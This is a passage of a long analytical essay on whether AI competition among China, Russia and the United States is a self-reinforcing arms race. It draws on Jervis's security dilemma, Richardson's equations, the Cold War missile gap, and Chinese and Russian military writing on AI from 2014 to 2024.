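# Whether AI competition between China, Russia and the United States is a self-reinforcing race

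## What makes a race self-reinforcing, and how to recognise one

China, Russia and the United States all treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of military and economic power. Many officials and analysts describe their competition as a self-reinforcing race, in which an advance in one country alarms the other two, they speed up, and this in turn alarms the country that moved first. Much policy depends on whether that description is right. If it is, a government can slow its rivals by slowing down, or at least by alarming them less. If each government would have built much the same things without rivals, restraint by one will do little to slow the others.

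A self-reinforcing race is a competition in which one state's advance causes a rival to speed up, and the rival's response causes the first state to speed up again. In a one-way reaction, one state responds to another, but the other does not respond in turn. The two are superficially alike because in both, a state speeds up and cites a rival as the reason.

The older idea behind both is the arms race, which is unusually fast, reciprocal growth in the forces or weapons of rival states. The sporting metaphor is slightly misleading because, as Smith (2020) points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, arming states have no finish line as runners do.

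The term "arms race" fits AI awkwardly, because AI is a general-purpose technology that people use, like electricity, across the whole economy and not only in weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that scholars in this field mostly reject the term for AI competition as a whole for this reason, though they accept that the competition could include an arms race in military applications. The American analyst Paul Scharre disputes the term even for military AI. Much of the competition concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, which private companies mostly build. Some companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Unlike a new battleship, an advance released this way may help a rival as much as it worries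 them.

### Fear or ambition

Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) is the standard account of how states that want no war still come to arm against one another. The steps one state takes to be safer make others less safe. Britain before 1914 needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. The Germans knew that their colonies and merchant ships were vulnerable to it. British ministers often overlooked this and saw the new German fleet as a weapon aimed at Britain.

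One of his footnotes shows the dilemma at work inside an office. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered a railway towards Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build. It weighed three outcomes: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build and the advantages cancel out. On that list building was the obvious choice. The memorandum never mentioned the fourth possibility, that neither side would build and both would keep their money. (Game theorists know a similar trap as the prisoner's dilemma.)

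In Jervis's account, two failures of empathy make the security dilemma worse. A government knows that its own weapons are defensive and assumes its rivals know it too. When they arm in reply, it concludes they must be planning an attack, since it thinks they have nothing to fear. In the 1949 hearings on the NATO treaty, for example, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation that felt threatened should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth".

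Jervis called this process the spiral model. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, summarises it as a process in which states that seek only security can still fuel competition. On the rival account, or deterrence view, one side wants to expand and the other arms to stop it. The two views imply opposite policies, because reassurance eases a spiral but invites more pressure from an expansionist state. Jervis's example of the second case is British policy towards Hitler in the 1930s, when the government was so alert to the security dilemma that it mistook an aggressor for a state acting out of fear.

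Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, argues that behaviour alone rarely shows whether a state is acting from hope of gain or fear of loss, because both can lead to the same hostile act. Historians have to go to the archives, and even then the answer may depend on how far back they trace the chain of motives. When the Soviet leader Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962, he seemed to be protecting Cuba and the Soviet Union. Later scholarship suggests that he wanted to put pressure on the Western position in Berlin, which is an offensive motive. But he probably cared about Berlin because he wanted to prop up East Germany and keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands, which makes the motive look defensive again. Anyone who says that Beijing or Moscow acts from fear today has to rely on a thinner record of doctrine, speeches, budgets and the occasional leak.

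An expansionist state and its worried neighbour can keep arming in response to each other, just as two worried states can. So evidence that Beijing is motivated by fear or by ambition would not settle whether the race is self-reinforcing.

Jervis also explains why some rivalries calm down by themselves. If defence is cheaper than attack, one side can offset the other's new weapons with a smaller addition of its own. The first side's response is then smaller still, and the build-up dies out. Where attack has the advantage and wars look likely to be short, governments cannot wait for clear evidence, so they react early and hard. With AI, nobody could say which case applied. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, Meserole (2018) identified military planners' uncertainty about how a rival would use AI in battle and about how powerful AI would turn out to be. He thought either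 uncertainty was enough to make an existing dilemma worse.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who also worked on the mathematics of weather, began to write equations for the causes of war while he served with an ambulance unit in the First World War. His model of an arms race has two of them:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x is the level of country A's arms, y is the level of country B's, and dx/dt is the speed at which A's arms grow. The term ky makes A build faster the more arms B has, and k measures the strength of this reaction. The term −ax, which Richardson called fatigue, slows A's building because of the cost of the arms it already has. The constant g stands for grievance, a push to arm that does not depend on B's arms. For country B, the constants l, b and h correspond to k, a and g. *The impact of hostility on the stability of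 an arms race model*, a later mathematical treatment, describes k and l as measures of mutual fear and a and b as "internal brakes".

If both sides stop growing, both rates are zero, and a little algebra gives the level at which A settles:

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

The product kl in the denominator represents the feedback loop between the two countries. If either country ignores the other, k or l is zero, so kl is zero. If kl grows as large as ab, there is no longer a level at which the two can settle.

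Invented numbers illustrate how much this matters. Let a = b = 0.6 and g = h = 1, so ab = 0.36 throughout.

| Reaction of A (k) | Reaction of B (l) | kl | A settles at | B settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.06 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 | never | never |

If neither country reacts to the other, grievance alone takes each to 1.67. If only A reacts, A climbs to about 3.06 and B stays at 1.67, so there are more weapons but no feedback loop. If both react, each levels off at 10, six times the level without reaction. If the reaction coefficients k and l are both raised to 0.7, growth never stops, because kl then exceeds ab.

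In the third row, if A permanently adds one unit of arms, B's resting level rises by 0.5/0.6, or 0.83 units. A responds by adding 0.83 × 0.83, or 0.69 units. The next round adds 0.48, and each later round adds less, which is the shrinking reaction Jervis describes. In the fourth row, each round adds 1.36 units for every unit added in the round before.

So a race can be self-reinforcing without escalating without limit. People who call a race self-reinforcing often mean the kind in the last row, but most of their evidence would fit the second or third row.

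The opposite mistake is to infer a loop from fast growth on both sides. Richardson did something like this when he took the exponential growth of military spending by the two European alliances between 1908 and 1914 as support for his model. Smith points out that purely internal forces in each country, such as a strong arms industry, can produce the same curve without either country reacting to the other, and so can two countries both responding to a third. He reports that most surveys of the statistical tests find little evidence of stable equations of Richardson's type in military spending data. India and Pakistan appeared to fit the model better from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern then seems to have broken down, at about the time both went nuclear. Estimates also change with the researcher's choice of exchange rate or control variables.

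Some scholars reject the whole approach. Smith quotes the peace researcher Dieter Senghaas, who called the action-reaction scheme "at least highly dubious, if not completely false" and argued that countries arm mainly because of the internal needs of their own weapons policies.

Even as a thinking aid, the model leaves out a good deal that matters for AI. It has only two countries, and adding a third can change the result completely. With the numbers from the third row, any two countries settle at 10. If a country C is added and each state reacts at 0.5 to each of the other two, the three never settle, because the combined pull of 1.0 on each exceeds the brake of 0.6.

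The model also leaves out technology. The variable x counts arms, so it cannot show that an invention has made half the stock obsolete. Smith cites an argument by the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that new military technologies with increasing returns, where each further investment yields more than the last, should end the use of this kind of model. Under increasing returns, a rivalry may settle at any of several levels of arms, some high and some low, and the weaker side has a reason to switch to a different technology.

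The equations also treat each country as a single decision maker that builds weapons in response to another country's weapons. Meserole notes that militaries developed most major military technologies of the past, while commercial firms drive AI. A company may train a larger model because customers will pay for it, or because a competitor in the same city has just done so, but in the national figures either will look like the state reacting to a foreign power. The equations further assume that A knows y, when in practice a government reacts to its estimate of y, which can be badly wrong. Richardson himself called the equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

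### The missile gap

The best-known wrong estimate followed real Soviet successes. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent, and on 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The United States responded by starting or accelerating about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once, according to *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history by Bird and Bird published by the CIA. The country also put money into science teaching and student aid.

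Washington did not know how many missiles the Soviets were deploying. The CIA had almost no well-placed agents, and its U-2 spy planes photographed the test sites but not most of the places where missiles might be deployed. In February 1959 Khrushchev said that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. American agencies then guessed at the numbers. According to the *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack (1961)*, the Army and Navy had forecast 50 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, the CIA 150 and the Air Force 200. The Air Force forecast for mid-1963 was 700. Bird and Bird do not find it surprising that the highest forecasts came from the Air Force, the service that stood to gain most from a large American missile programme.

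John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the charge that Eisenhower had let a "missile gap" open. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defence, said in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Robert McNamara* that his first task was to measure the gap, and that it took about three weeks to find that it was in America's favour.

The formal estimates of Soviet long-range missile strength changed more slowly. Corona satellites began returning photographs in August 1960, and in the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. A memorandum from that year in the State Department's historical series called the current estimate of 50 to 100 launchers "probably too high". In September the intelligence agencies cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, which the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet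 Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* calls a "sharp downward revision".

The American build-up continued even after the threat had shrunk. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* shows the number of Minuteman missiles, the new American ICBM, rising from 150 in 1963 to 900 in 1967. In December 1963 McNamara told allied ministers in his *NATO Ministerial Meeting Remarks* (1963) that the number of warheads on alert had more than doubled in 24 months. Nearly all of that increase came after the agencies had abandoned the claim of a missile gap.

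McNamara told the National Security Archive that he set the size of the Minuteman force by asking what the Soviets could build in the seven years it would take to design and deploy it. The Strategic Air Command wanted 10,000 missiles, the head of the Air Force cut that to 3,000, and McNamara recommended 1,000. He did not know what the Soviets intended, so he planned for what they were capable of, and they built less than they could have. His 1967 speech "Mutual Deterrence" made this a general principle, saying that security depends on assuming "a worst plausible case".

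That method is sensible for one government. When two governments use it, each arms against the most the other could do, which gives the other some of the evidence for its next forecast. McNamara came to this view. In the part of the speech reproduced by the arms control blog Arms Control Wonk (2014), he said that actions on either side, "or even realistically potential actions", trigger reactions on the other. Nearby in the speech, he described a different cause, a "mad momentum" in nuclear weaponry, by which he meant the pressure from many directions to buy any weapon that works well.

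The Soviets also built up their force. A declassified American estimate posted by The Black Vault, a website that collects such documents, puts their operational ICBM launchers at 1,527 in October 1972, about 120 of them possibly meant for targets in Europe. This time American analysts had underestimated the Soviets. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* says that the estimates of the 1960s missed how much the Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American force. McNamara believed that the American surplus had stimulated this build-up. If he was right, the race was reinforcing itself, because a Soviet test and a boast had led the United States to build a thousand missiles, which then led the Soviets to build a real force larger than the one Khrushchev had invented.

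The evidence for the American half of that loop is decent, but the evidence for the Soviet half is thinner. McNamara could speak with authority about his own calculations, but he was judging Soviet motives from the outside, some 35 years later. A Soviet force 50% larger than the 1,000 Minuteman missiles could reflect overcorrection by a frightened government, as the spiral view would suggest, or a wish to be ahead, as the deterrence view would suggest. The National Institute for Public Policy's *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (2021) disputes the action-reaction account of the Cold War altogether.

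### Five questions for any episode

Both the equations and the missile gap suggest what to ask when somebody says that one country's AI programme is a response to another's.

1. Did decision makers name the rival's move as the reason? This is the easiest evidence to find and the easiest to fake. Officials who want money have every reason to mention a foreign threat, as the Air Force's forecasts showed. A statement counts for more if it comes from a private document, or from somebody who gained nothing by making it.

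2. Does the timing fit? A programme that began before the rival's move cannot be a response to it. Large programmes take years, however, and a government may be answering a forecast, as McNamara was. In that case the forecast has to be on record before the decision.

3. Does the response copy or counter the move? Before the First World War Britain tied the size of its fleet to the next two largest navies combined. That is matching, and it leaves a clear trace in the numbers. Castle builders and the makers of siege engines raced too, each with a different product. Countering is often the stronger sign, because a counter makes little sense except against a particular opponent. A country may copy a useful machine simply because it is useful, and with a general-purpose technology that happens all the time.

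4. Would it have happened anyway? Commercial demand, service rivalry and the pull of a working technology can all produce a build-up that looks like a reaction. The growth of the American alert force after September 1961 is a warning here, since it went on when its supposed cause had gone. One can rarely answer this question with confidence. It helps to look for similar spending in countries with no such rival, or for plans that predate the alarm.

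5. Did the rival react in turn? Without a yes here there may be a reaction, even a large and expensive one, but there is no loop. The first four questions then apply all over again to the second country's response.

An episode can provide some evidence without passing every test, and some tests matter more than others. The fourth usually does most to weaken a claim that one country reacted to another. People most often skip the fifth.

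### Three states, six links

With two countries there are two links to examine, A's reaction to B and B's reaction to A. With China, Russia and the United States there are six, because each may react to each of the other two. Good evidence that China reacts to American moves is not evidence that the United States reacts to Chinese moves, and evidence for either link is not evidence about the four links that involve Russia.

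Each of the three pairs of countries could form its own loop, in which each country's advances spur the other. All three countries could also form a longer loop, in which American advances spur China, Chinese advances spur Russia and Russian advances spur the United States, even if no two countries directly spur each other. Showing that this longer loop exists would require evidence for all three steps.

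An advance by one of the three states need not alarm both of the others. A state will welcome an increase in the strength of a likely ally. Jervis observes that after Hitler's rise, Britain and France each felt safer when the other acquired new weapons. If China or Russia sees the other's military AI this way, the coefficient for its response in Richardson's model is zero or even negative. A negative coefficient means that an advance by one partner gives the other a reason to build less.

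## 1991 to 2019: how China and Russia came to fear a generational gap

In January 1991 an American-led coalition went to war to drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. For more than five weeks its aircraft, including stealth aircraft and others carrying precision-guided bombs, crippled Iraq's air defences and command posts. The ground war that followed lasted about a hundred hours. Iraq had one of the largest armies in the world and plenty of Soviet and Chinese equipment. It resembled China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), in both respects, which probably worried the PLA's officers.

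In *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, Puranen and Kukkola (2025) rank the Gulf War with the Napoleonic wars and the two world wars as one of the few that changed how soldiers everywhere thought about fighting. The United States now had an uncontested lead in information technology, precision weapons and stealth, and the PLA failed to keep up, according to Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study of Chinese military writing on AI for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. When AI came along, Kania writes, the PLA feared another "generational gap", meaning it would again be a technological era behind the American military.

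Chinese military theory gives the phrase a more exact sense than it has in English. Theorists divide the history of war into stages, which Puranen and Kukkola list as cold weapons such as swords, then firearms, then mechanised war with tanks and aircraft, and then "informatised" war, in which networks link sensors to precision weapons. The leaders of the PLA and the Communist Party decide officially which stage the world has reached. The theory is Marxist in origin and holds that material conditions determine how armies can fight, and that an army that does not adapt will lose. In a 2002 white paper, the Chinese government announced that war was moving towards informatisation. *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence* (Dahm, 2020) describes how officers then argued in print about what this required of them.

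The next stage is intelligentized warfare, the PLA's term for war in which AI is as central as information networks are today. Anyone who believes in such stages would consider being a stage behind worse than having fewer or older weapons, because it means preparing for the wrong kind of war.

### The Third Offset

In late 2014 Chuck Hagel, the American secretary of defence, announced the Third Offset, an initiative to keep America's military lead through robotics, autonomy and AI. In Pentagon usage, an offset uses better technology to make up for an opponent's greater numbers. Nuclear weapons had done this in the 1950s, and precision weapons and stealth from the 1970s. Robert Work, the deputy secretary, said the Third Offset's building blocks included learning machines, teams of soldiers and robots, and autonomous weapons. Kania notes that the initiative was partly meant to reinforce deterrence,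 so rivals were supposed to notice it.

PLA researchers did notice American progress in military AI. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* covers 140 Chinese articles from 1988 to 2022 with both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. The earliest was about software to help commanders make decisions. The United States was moving fast in this field, and the article's author, Qian Xiaojiang, thought China should have "some sense of urgency". Few Chinese writers wrote about the subject again until 2015, when the number of articles began to climb. Ninety of the 140 articles mention the United States, and they name it more often than all other countries combined.

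One of these writers, Wang Li, argued in a 2017 article that the Americans had announced the Third Offset to widen their lead. Wang warned of a "huge generation gap" if China missed its chance, and called for vigorous research into military AI. Wang worked for China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned company that makes military electronics and stood to gain from such research. Wang may have been sincere, but this interest makes the article weaker evidence of fear than it looks. The Air Force's missile forecasts of the 1950s deserve suspicion for the same reason.

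The timing of the rise is also ambiguous, because deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI, was taking off worldwide in the same years. According to Kania, Chinese researchers were already publishing more papers on it than Americans by 2014, the year of Hagel's announcement. The number of articles with "intelligent" in the title would have risen after 2015 even without the Third Offset. The Third Offset explains the articles' content better than their timing, especially why they discussed the United States so often and why so many described AI as a contest that China was losing.

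Some of the work began too early to have been a response to the 2014 initiative. Liu Zhong, a researcher at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, had led a team on intelligent command systems since 2006, and by December 2015 some units had received a system to try out. American research may still have influenced the project. In the mid-2000s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran a programme called Deep Green, which tried to predict how a battle would develop and suggest courses of action to the commander. PLA researchers later studied its English-language documents in detail.

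They also borrowed freely in other ways. Kania found that the PLA's list of uses for AI matched American priorities fairly closely. Chinese military theory includes the American distinction between a human "in the loop", who approves each of a machine's actions, and one "on the loop", who only supervises. The distinction even appears in a Chinese patent for controlling several drones at once. This shows close attention to the United States, though copying alone is weak evidence of fear.

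### AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, an ancient Chinese board game. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the best Chinese player. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979 and usually draws its lessons from other countries' wars, but Kania writes that this time it learned from a game. Lee's defeat prompted high-level seminars. One commentator likened the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. The Joint Staff Department, which helps to run the PLA's operations, took the result as proof of AI's "tremendous potential" in command and planning.

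The comparison has limits because both players in Go see the whole board and neither can cheat. PLA researchers themselves pointed out that learning algorithms need a lot of data, which is hard to get on a real opponent.

The most cited and downloaded of the 140 articles in *The US Factor* explained how AlphaGo worked and what an army might do with it. Hu Xiaofeng, a major general at the PLA's National Defence University, co-wrote it. In another article that year, Hu argued that falling behind in AI would be worse than falling behind in mechanisation or informatisation. A country that is late to mechanise can buy or build new equipment. Informatisation takes longer, because networks need time and scale, but a latecomer can still catch up gradually. With AI, Hu thought, a war might come before the latecomer had caught up: "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up".

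Hu gave no evidence that AI would behave this way, and nobody had any in 2016. But a planner who accepts the argument must act before seeing what the other side does. Jervis expected governments in this situation to react early and hard.

Some foreign analysts called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment". The shock was similar, but the cause was different. The Soviet state built both Sputnik and the military rocket that launched it, whereas AlphaGo was built by a civilian laboratory with an American owner and had no military purpose. The American government had taken no action that it could have held back from. If Chinese officers speed up military programmes in response to a civilian result like this one, American military restraint will do little to reassure them.

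### The plan of July 2017

Two months after Ke Jie's defeat, China's State Council, the national cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. It has three steps, which Puranen and Kukkola summarise:

- by 2020, Chinese applications of AI were to reach the level of the most advanced countries;
- by 2025, China was to make major breakthroughs and lead in at least some applications;
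- by 2030, it was to lead the world in the theory, technology and application of AI.

The last step set a target of one trillion yuan, then about $150 billion, for the AI industry. Only a small part of the plan concerns national defence. It lists support for command decisions, simulation and war-gaming, and military equipment, but gives no details of military applications. It also calls for "military-civil fusion", the policy of sharing research and resources between the armed forces and the civilian economy. China has published no separate strategy for military AI, though the PLA had already begun to fund such projects.

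In October 2016 the White House issued two reports, one on preparing for AI and one on research strategy. Many Chinese strategists took them as a sign that Washington was about to make AI a national priority. Some Western analysts later found that the Chinese plan resembled these reports in both its broad aims and its detailed recommendations. *The US Factor* treats the plan as a quick imitation of them.

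The imitation seems real, but China's AI policy began before it. Made in China 2025, the industrial plan the government published in May 2015, included intelligent manufacturing and robotics. The government then published a three-year plan for the AI industry in May 2016 and added AI to its national science plan that August. All three came before the White House reports, and the first came before AlphaGo's match with Lee. They were mainly economic plans. The consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers expected AI to add 26% to China's GDP by 2030, and a gain of that size is enough reason for a government to want AI.

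In 2015, Li Yanhong, the chief executive of the search company Baidu, began campaigning for a national "China Brain" project. Kania thinks that later government policy may partly reflect this lobbying for funding. In March 2017, the government opened a national laboratory for deep learning and put Baidu in charge of it.

Canada had no military rival to catch up with in AI, yet it announced a national AI strategy in March 2017, four months before China did. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that China would very probably have had a large AI programme even without Hagel or AlphaGo. American moves more plausibly explain when China's national plan appeared, how it was laid out and why AI rose so fast among the PLA's priorities.

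### Overtaking on the bend

The officers who warned about a gap also saw an opportunity. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the science and technology commission of China's top military body, said, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" He urged the PLA to attempt what Chinese writers call *wandao chaoche*, overtaking on a bend. A driver who takes a corner more tightly can pass a faster car, and a military that has been behind for decades may likewise be able to pass the leader when technology changes direction.

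The theory of stages supports this hope as well as the fear, because if AI opens a new era, the American advantage in the old one matters less. Puranen and Kukkola report that many Chinese scholars believe a first mover in AI could challenge American dominance even if it had converted only a small share of its forces.

Kania concluded that the PLA meant to overtake the United States and thought itself close to doing so, but *The US Factor* describes a good deal of admiration for the Americans and an ambition to catch up, with little talk of passing them. The difference may come from who wrote the sources. Kania gave more space to national plans and to public statements by Xi Jinping, China's leader, and his senior generals, whereas the 140 articles include many by engineers and academics with more reason to dwell on what was missing.

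Not everyone in China wanted to hurry. In 2022 Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned that reforms based on a vague idea of AI and a lot of imagination could bring the PLA "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder", but few of the other writers shared their caution. Kania also expected the PLA's services to cite intelligentization when competing for resources, which would give each of them a reason to exaggerate the danger and the promise.

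### Technology surprise

In July 2019 the Chinese government published *China's National Defense in the New Era*, its first defence white paper in four years. The government listed "technology surprise and growing technological generation gap" among the risks to the country's military security. A technology surprise occurs when a rival suddenly fields a capability that a country cannot counter. The Chinese term, *jishu tuji*, is more alarming than the English, and China Brief's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"* translates it as "technology surprise attacks". The government also conceded that the PLA "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries".

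The white paper accused the United States of innovating "in pursuit of absolute military superiority". In the China Brief article, Kania reads the white paper as a reply to the American National Defense Strategy of 2018, which focused on sharpening the American military's competitive advantage. This is about as clear as public evidence gets on question 1 of the five, whether decision makers named the rival's move as the reason.

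The white paper is still public evidence, and Kania also calls it an exercise in signalling and propaganda. A government that describes itself as behind can present a build-up as self-defence, and The Diplomat's *Innovation in the New Era of Chinese Military Power* (2019) raises the possibility that American initiatives helped to justify larger budgets for new technology. The official English text also differs from the Chinese in places. Dahm points out that intelligent warfare is "on the horizon" in the English version, whereas in the Chinese there are already signs of it.

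Articles that Chinese specialists write for one another are therefore a useful check. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022, then concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. People in the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. Most of the authors he studied thought the United States was ahead.

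Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy reported that some military data existed only on paper. Others worried that China's military, with no combat experience for four decades, had little realistic data to train its AI systems on, and that exercises were a poor substitute. The writers also criticized China's sensors, communications links, protection against cyberattack and testing. Many did not trust AI to behave predictably in battle. One group at Tsinghua University wrote that Chinese military AI was "still in its infancy", a judgment Bresnick suspects is too harsh.

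These articles are better evidence of real worry than the white paper, because the authors were writing for colleagues and open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. But civilian authors may not know about the PLA's secret capabilities, officers may know and be unable to say, and censors may have removed the most awkward articles. Authors who report a shortage of sensors may also want funding to develop them. Bresnick does not claim that the authors influenced policy. Despite their worry, most of them hoped to catch up with the United States or pass it.

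Satellite photographs helped end fears of a missile gap, but they cannot show how good another country's algorithms are. Chinese officers who fear a technology surprise, like their American counterparts, have no similar way to find out whether they are wrong.

### Russia: lag as a loss of sovereignty

Soviet officers also had a theory of stages. They counted three military-technical revolutions in modern times, which came with mechanisation, nuclear weapons and information technology. They understood the third unusually early, and Kania credits the Soviet Union with being first to work out the "reconnaissance-strike complex", a system that links sensors to long-range precision weapons so that forces can hit a target soon after finding it. But the technology to build one was mostly American, so Soviet theorists could describe in some detail a kind of war in which their own forces would be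 behind. After the Soviet collapse, Russian theorists took many of their ideas about networks and information superiority from the West.

Russia's interest in military robots predates the recent alarm about AI. In 2014 the defence ministry launched a classified programme to develop them through 2025, according to Samuel Bendett in CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (2024). The ministry approved it within weeks of Hagel's speech, too soon for a programme of that size to have been a response to the Third Offset.

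President Vladimir Putin made the most famous Russian statement about AI on 1 September 2017, when he told students that the leader in AI would be "the ruler of the world". He was speaking at an open lesson on Russia's future, which included videos about icebreakers, a space launch centre and telemedicine. According to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), more than a million schoolchildren were expected to watch online. Putin then added that nobody should have a monopoly on AI and promised that Russia would share what it knew, as the Associated Press reported in *Putin* (2017), but people who quote him usually leave this out.

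The French scholar Julien Nocetti has argued that Putin was responding to China's AI plan, which had come out six weeks earlier. The dates make this possible, but Puranen and Kukkola, who report his argument, give no other support for it, and Putin might have mentioned AI anyway when talking to schoolchildren about the future. If Nocetti is right, this is rare evidence that Russia was reacting to China.

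Within a few years, writers in both China and the United States were citing the remark as evidence of foreign ambition. Dahm found Chinese military authors quoting it, in articles with titles such as "The Quiet Rise of an Artificial Intelligence Arms Race", as a sign that the great powers were competing to dominate AI. In Washington, Paul Scharre quoted it in his preface to Kania's report, next to China's plan, as a sign that other nations had grasped what AI could do. The remark came from a school lesson, and as far as these texts show, no new weapon or budget backed it as it spread.

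Putin returned to the subject on 1 March 2018, in his annual address to parliament. He said that countries that rode the technological wave would surge ahead and the rest would drown in it. A country that fell behind and became dependent on others' technology would have less security and fewer economic opportunities, and in the end would face "the loss of its sovereignty". He said that this had nothing to do with the coming presidential election. RFE/RL's *Putin's 'State Of The Nation' Speech*, an annotated transcript, notes that the election was on 18 March and that his victory was all but certain.

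The warning was about much more than weapons. Baunov (2018), in *A Hi-Tech Russian Doll*, read the speech as a plan to build an economic and technological "West" inside Russia while remaining hostile to the real one. An article in Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, linked the speech to Russian ideas of technological sovereignty, the belief that a state is not fully independent if it depends on others for its key technologies.

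Russia's first national AI strategy, in 2019, was likewise one of several plans for a digital economy and society. Puranen and Kukkola trace the later shift towards military uses. In 2020 Putin called AI a military priority, to counter American and NATO advantages. In 2021 the government made it a priority of the next state arms programme. In July 2022, five months into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the defence ministry adopted a concept for developing and using weapons with AI. Putin's 2024 update of the national strategy presented AI as essential to Russia's technological independence and sovereignty.

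Bendett writes that US and NATO priorities and the demands of the fighting in Ukraine both shape Russia's military spending on AI. Spending driven by the first is a reaction to rivals, but the war would create demand for AI whatever the Americans did with it. He expects Russia to stay behind both the United States and China for some time, and thinks it may accept more risk in how it uses AI as it feels itself falling further behind. Richardson's equations don't include this kind of response. A country that cannot afford to build more may instead test less or hand more decisions to machines, and neither change would appear in its arms budget.

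### Two sets of military journals

Puranen and Kukkola studied whether Chinese and Russian military thinkers expect the same future. They collected Russian military and foreign policy journals, and Chinese books, academic articles and military newspapers, all from January 2014 to October 2024. They sorted what the writers said about AI into themes and reduced these to seven "core assumptions" for Russia and six for China. Four of the Russian assumptions roughly match Chinese ones.

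| Subject | Russian writers | Chinese writers |
|---|---|---|
| Command | AI supports the commander | Humans and AI decide together |
| Weapons | Robots fill the battlefield | Autonomous weapons replace people at the front |
| Information | The side with better information wins | The side that thinks and adapts faster wins |
| Military power | AI greatly improves it | AI transforms it and lets China leap ahead |
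| Listed for one country only | AI as a cheap answer to a stronger enemy; nuclear deterrence; sovereignty | New kinds of military unit; conflict short of open war |

China and Russia are most alike in their fear of the United States. Puranen and Kukkola conclude that the threat of falling behind it defines thinking in both countries. Writers in both also measure progress against American command networks, including the Pentagon's project to connect the sensors and weapons of all its services.

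Russian and Chinese writers fear different things. Russian writers tend to see AI more as a threat than an opportunity. They worry that it could help an enemy find and destroy nuclear forces in a first strike, or manipulate Russian society from outside. Some acknowledge the risks of an arms race but still consider military AI essential, because falling behind would endanger Russia's sovereignty. Their hopes are modest by comparison. AI might multiply the effect of existing weapons, by five to fifteen times in some estimates, or let Russia blunt a richer opponent's strengths at low cost. Chinese writers look further ahead and see more to gain. Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng, for example, imagine a distant phase in which machines with general intelligence command whole formations.

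Puranen and Kukkola suggest that China may be more optimistic than Russia because it is a rising power. Its industry is probably another reason. In 2017 China already had companies that could compete with American ones in some areas of AI, so its leaders could imagine overtaking the United States. Russian leaders had much less to build on. Bendett expects Russia to rely on China for AI technology now that Western sanctions have cut it off from other suppliers, even though the Russian government began by warning against dependence.

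The journals are limited as evidence. Puranen and Kukkola do not count how many writers held each view, so readers cannot tell whether a view was a consensus or came from a vocal group. They also say that Russian theorists and the Russian defence ministry often differ. While the theorists wrote about information superiority, the ministry kept preparing for limited high-technology wars and nuclear deterrence.

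There is also slight evidence of a link between China and Russia. Some Chinese authors cite Russia's progress with unmanned systems to show how much the PLA still has to do, and two of them wrote in 2017 that China trailed Russia and Israel in putting military AI to practical use. They used Russia as a benchmark for China's slow progress, which is different from fearing a Russian attack.

Both studies claim more about the American side of the loop than their evidence supports. Puranen and Kukkola write that if Washington changes its views on AI, Chinese and Russian thinking will probably change too, and that this "works in both directions". *The US Factor* describes a security dilemma in which anxiety drives both China and the United States to invest more. But both studies examine the writing of America's rivals in detail and barely examine decisions in Washington, which are the evidence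 needed to tell whether the United States reacted in turn.

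## From 2017: American alarm and the dispute over the term "arms race"

The competition would be self-reinforcing only if Chinese or Russian progress in AI sped up American programmes in turn. From 2018 the Pentagon claimed more and more plainly that it did. But Pentagon officials also gave other reasons for their programmes, and their best-known early AI programme began with a problem that had little to do with China or Russia.

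### Too much video

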